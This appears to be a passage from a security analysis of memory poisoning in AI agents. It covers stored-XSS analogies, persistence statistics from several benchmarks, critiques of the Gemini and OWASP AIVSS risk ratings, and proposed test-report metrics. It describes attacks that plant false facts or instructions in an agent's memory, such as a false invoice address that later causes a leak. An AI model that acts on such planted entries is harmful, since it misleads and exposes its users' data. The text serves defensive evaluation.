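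Anthropic's response to Cisco's attack on Claude Code illustrates the difference. Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt, but this would not by itself have deleted hostile text from a memory file that an attacker had already altered. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) calls the change the right fix for the path Cisco had found, and raises the question of how many other tools still trust whatever they have stored. The post was published by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its widely used lists of software security risks, and written by a co-lead of its work on memory poisoning who also took part in Cisco's research.

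### Stored and reflected cross-site scripting

Web security has long distinguished persistent attacks from one-off ones. In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's code to a visitor's browser, which runs it as though it were part of the site. In the reflected form, the attacker puts the code in a link. When someone clicks the link, the site copies the code into the page it sends back, and the browser runs it. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the code in something the site saves, such as a comment, and it runs for everyone who later opens the page. Security teams generally treat the stored form as more serious because one submission can do harm many times.

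Xie and colleagues modeled their account of memory attacks on stored cross-site scripting. In both, the attacker acts once and the harm comes later, during someone's ordinary use of the system. The repair also has the same two parts. A web developer has to fix the comment form and delete the hostile comments already in the database.

The comparison to stored cross-site scripting makes memory poisoning look easier to fix than it is. A web developer can encode a comment so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it, and browsers do this reliably. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they receive instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens.

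A stored script is also more predictable than a planted entry, because the browser runs it each time, while the agents in Xie and colleagues' tests acted on only about two thirds of the planted content that reached their context. An administrator can search the database for the script because it stays as the attacker wrote it, whereas a memory system may have reworded a planted entry. A planted false fact, such as a false billing address, contains nothing that resembles code. It is more like a fraudulent record in a company's customer database, which does harm because people rely on it. This is a large gap in the analogy, because planted facts were the most successful kind of attack in the same tests.

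A hostile comment can reach every visitor to a page, while an entry planted in an agent's memory typically affects one user, unless several people or agents share that memory.

Xie and colleagues also compare the spread of planted content to taint tracking, a technique that follows untrusted data through a program and raises an alarm if the data reaches a sensitive operation. This comparison fits the copying and merging of memory entries better than the one to cross-site scripting. But software can record exactly how a conventional program moves data, and it is much harder to determine which sentence in the context influenced a model's summary.

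Their paper also distinguishes how an attack arrives from how long it lasts. Hostile text can come from the user's own message or from outside content, and in either case its effect can end with the session or outlast it. The "Summarize with AI" buttons on some companies' websites show why both matter. The prompt arrives in a link, as in reflected cross-site scripting, but it is written to create a lasting memory.

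### Is persistence a separate risk?

A team with limited time might well start by preventing injection, because in the formula no later session can go wrong if w is zero. But persistence multiplies the harm from an injection failure by an amount that varies too much to ignore. In the optimized tests, GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti had 0.04 harmful later sessions for each harmful exposure session, and Luna with A-MEM had about 17. An injection test could also miss some bad writes. For example, an agent that reads a false billing address and saves it as information could pass the test because it hasn't obeyed a hidden instruction.

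Memory is easier to repair than a model's weights because a user can delete an entry or turn memory off. In the illustrative example, one thorough cleaning a year would cut the average chance of having a planted entry from 17 to about 9 percent, and weekly cleaning would cut it to less than 0.2 percent. These gains depend on recognizing the entry and finding its copies. In *MemSecBench*, agents asked to repair their own memories succeeded only 56 percent of the time. How often users check their agents' memories is unknown, so it is hard to say how much cleaning protects them in practice.

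Harmless entries can also crowd out planted ones, which reduced the risk considerably in the *MemoryDojo* runs that began with about 50 conversations. But the exposure session was still a poor measure of that risk. These runs had an average of 21 later sessions, which gave the remaining influence more time to act. With Memora, each exposure led to an average of 1.1 harmful later sessions, compared with 0.2 harmful exposure sessions. Later harm was greater than immediate harm in four of the five systems, and the fifth, Letta, had no later harm.

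Many planted entries do seem to cause little harm. An entry that gives the wrong favorite brand may never matter, and an assessor who counted every write as a serious compromise would exaggerate the danger. But the harm also depends on what the agent can do, which may change while the entry is in memory. The false note about invoices is fairly harmless in an assistant that only drafts text. If the user later connects an email account, the same note can cause a leak without another hostile document or another failure of the input filter. A rating made when the note was stored would then be out of date.

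Persistence is best treated as a factor that enlarges and prolongs an injection failure, not as an independent cause of harm. It still deserves separate tests, because neither the immediate failure rate nor a fix to the input route shows what remains in memory.

### Two ways to rate the risk

Formal risk ratings could account for duration, but two prominent ones do so poorly. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each attack's impact level is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood score is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, expertise and user interaction it requires. A table combines the two into a risk rating.

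Ten of the 14 attacks were rated high risk or worse. The only one based on long-term memory, a planted entry that spreads disinformation, was rated low, the lowest rating of all. An attack that made Gemini promote a crowdfunding project during a single session was rated medium, although it had the same likelihood level as the memory attack.

This difference may come from a slip. The paper's text describes the safety impact of disinformation as minor, the same as for the promotion, but the summary table lists it as negligible. In the method's risk table, a very likely attack with minor impact is a medium risk, so both attacks would have been medium risks if the summary table had matched the text.

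Even equal ratings would be odd for two attacks if one ends with the session and the other continues for months. None of the impact or likelihood factors measures duration or recurrence. An assessor could partly compensate by adding together repeated losses. The method treats a loss under $100 as minor and one under $1,000 as moderate, so a single unauthorized $10 transfer is minor, but a year of monthly transfers totals $120 and is moderate. The operational scale also depends on the effort needed to undo the damage, which could include finding and deleting a memory. Nassi and colleagues nevertheless rated the operational impact of the planted entry as negligible.

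The low rating applies to the attacker's goal more than to memory poisoning in general. The team didn't demonstrate a memory attack and cited Rehberger's work on Gemini instead. Under the same rating method, a planted entry that leaked the user's emails would have a critical privacy impact.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts, gives the problem its own category, ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning). This makes it harder for a developer to overlook the memory store, but it doesn't show how serious a particular case is.

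For that, OWASP has a separate scoring system called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, which runs from 0 to 10, and adds an amount for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

added score = (10 - CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

Each factor can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The persistence factor is 0 if the agent has no memory, 0.5 if its memory lasts only for a session, and 1 if it has long-term memory. The threat multiplier depends on whether a working attack exists and is normally 0.97. Effective protections can reduce the total by up to a third.

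In OWASP's example of memory poisoning, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8, which is 4.2 below the maximum of 10, and the ten factors add up to 7.5. The added score is therefore 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a rounded total of 8.9, which moves the case from medium to high severity.

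Persistence contributes very little to that increase. If the agent's memory lasted only for a session and nothing else changed, the total would be 8.7. The formula also gives the same result whether an entry lasts a week or a year, although the chance of having a planted entry differed almost fiftyfold between those two cases in the illustrative example.

OWASP warns that its scores rank severity and that the distances between them have no fixed meaning. The CVSS score in the example already reflects lasting damage, because OWASP rated the effect on the data as high, citing permanent corruption of the memory. OWASP recommends shorter retention when an agent's features account for most of the score, but cutting retention from a year to a week wouldn't change the persistence factor. An assessor could still lower the total by counting short retention as a protection.

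The categories in the scoring system also overlap, so two assessors could reasonably classify the same attack differently. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker adds instructions to a marketing agent's long-term memory over several weeks. OWASP classifies this as goal manipulation instead of memory manipulation.

The low rating for Gemini concerns an outsider who spreads disinformation, while the 8.9 for the public relations agent concerns an insider whose attack leaks company data, so the two are compatible. Neither rating method uses dwell time as an input.

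### What a test report should state

A developer or buyer needs at least five figures to judge what one exposure can lead to:

| Measure | What the tester counts | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate | Exposures that leave a planted entry, including a reworded one | The number of exposures, and whether the memory was empty at the start |
| Per-session reach | Later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wants | The share of sessions on the attacker's topic |
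| Per-run reach | Runs with at least one such session | The number of later sessions in each run |
| Dwell time | Sessions or days for which the entry or a copy can still act | The number of entries still present when the test ended |
| Success of removal | Cases in which the agent behaves normally after a cleanup | The number of harmless notes lost in the cleanup |

The result for the exposure session also belongs in the report, listed separately. Retrieval and use rates help a developer decide what to repair if the report states whether each rate covers all runs or only runs where the memory write succeeded.

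A result of zero should be reported with the number of runs. Letta had no harmful later sessions in 124 runs with a crowded memory. If those runs were independent, a system that goes wrong in 2.4 percent of runs would still show no harmful sessions about one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is larger because the 124 runs reuse the same 31 task sequences.

Dwell time is the hardest figure to obtain. If the entry is still in memory when a 60-session test ends, the tester knows only that it lasts at least 60 sessions. A vendor could learn more by leaving harmless marked entries in test accounts for several months and checking periodically whether the software still loads them.

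A test of removal should check the agent's behavior as well as its memory store, because a search for the attacker's words can miss a reworded copy. In the invoice case, the tester would delete the false preference, ask the agent to bill another client, and check who receives the invoice.
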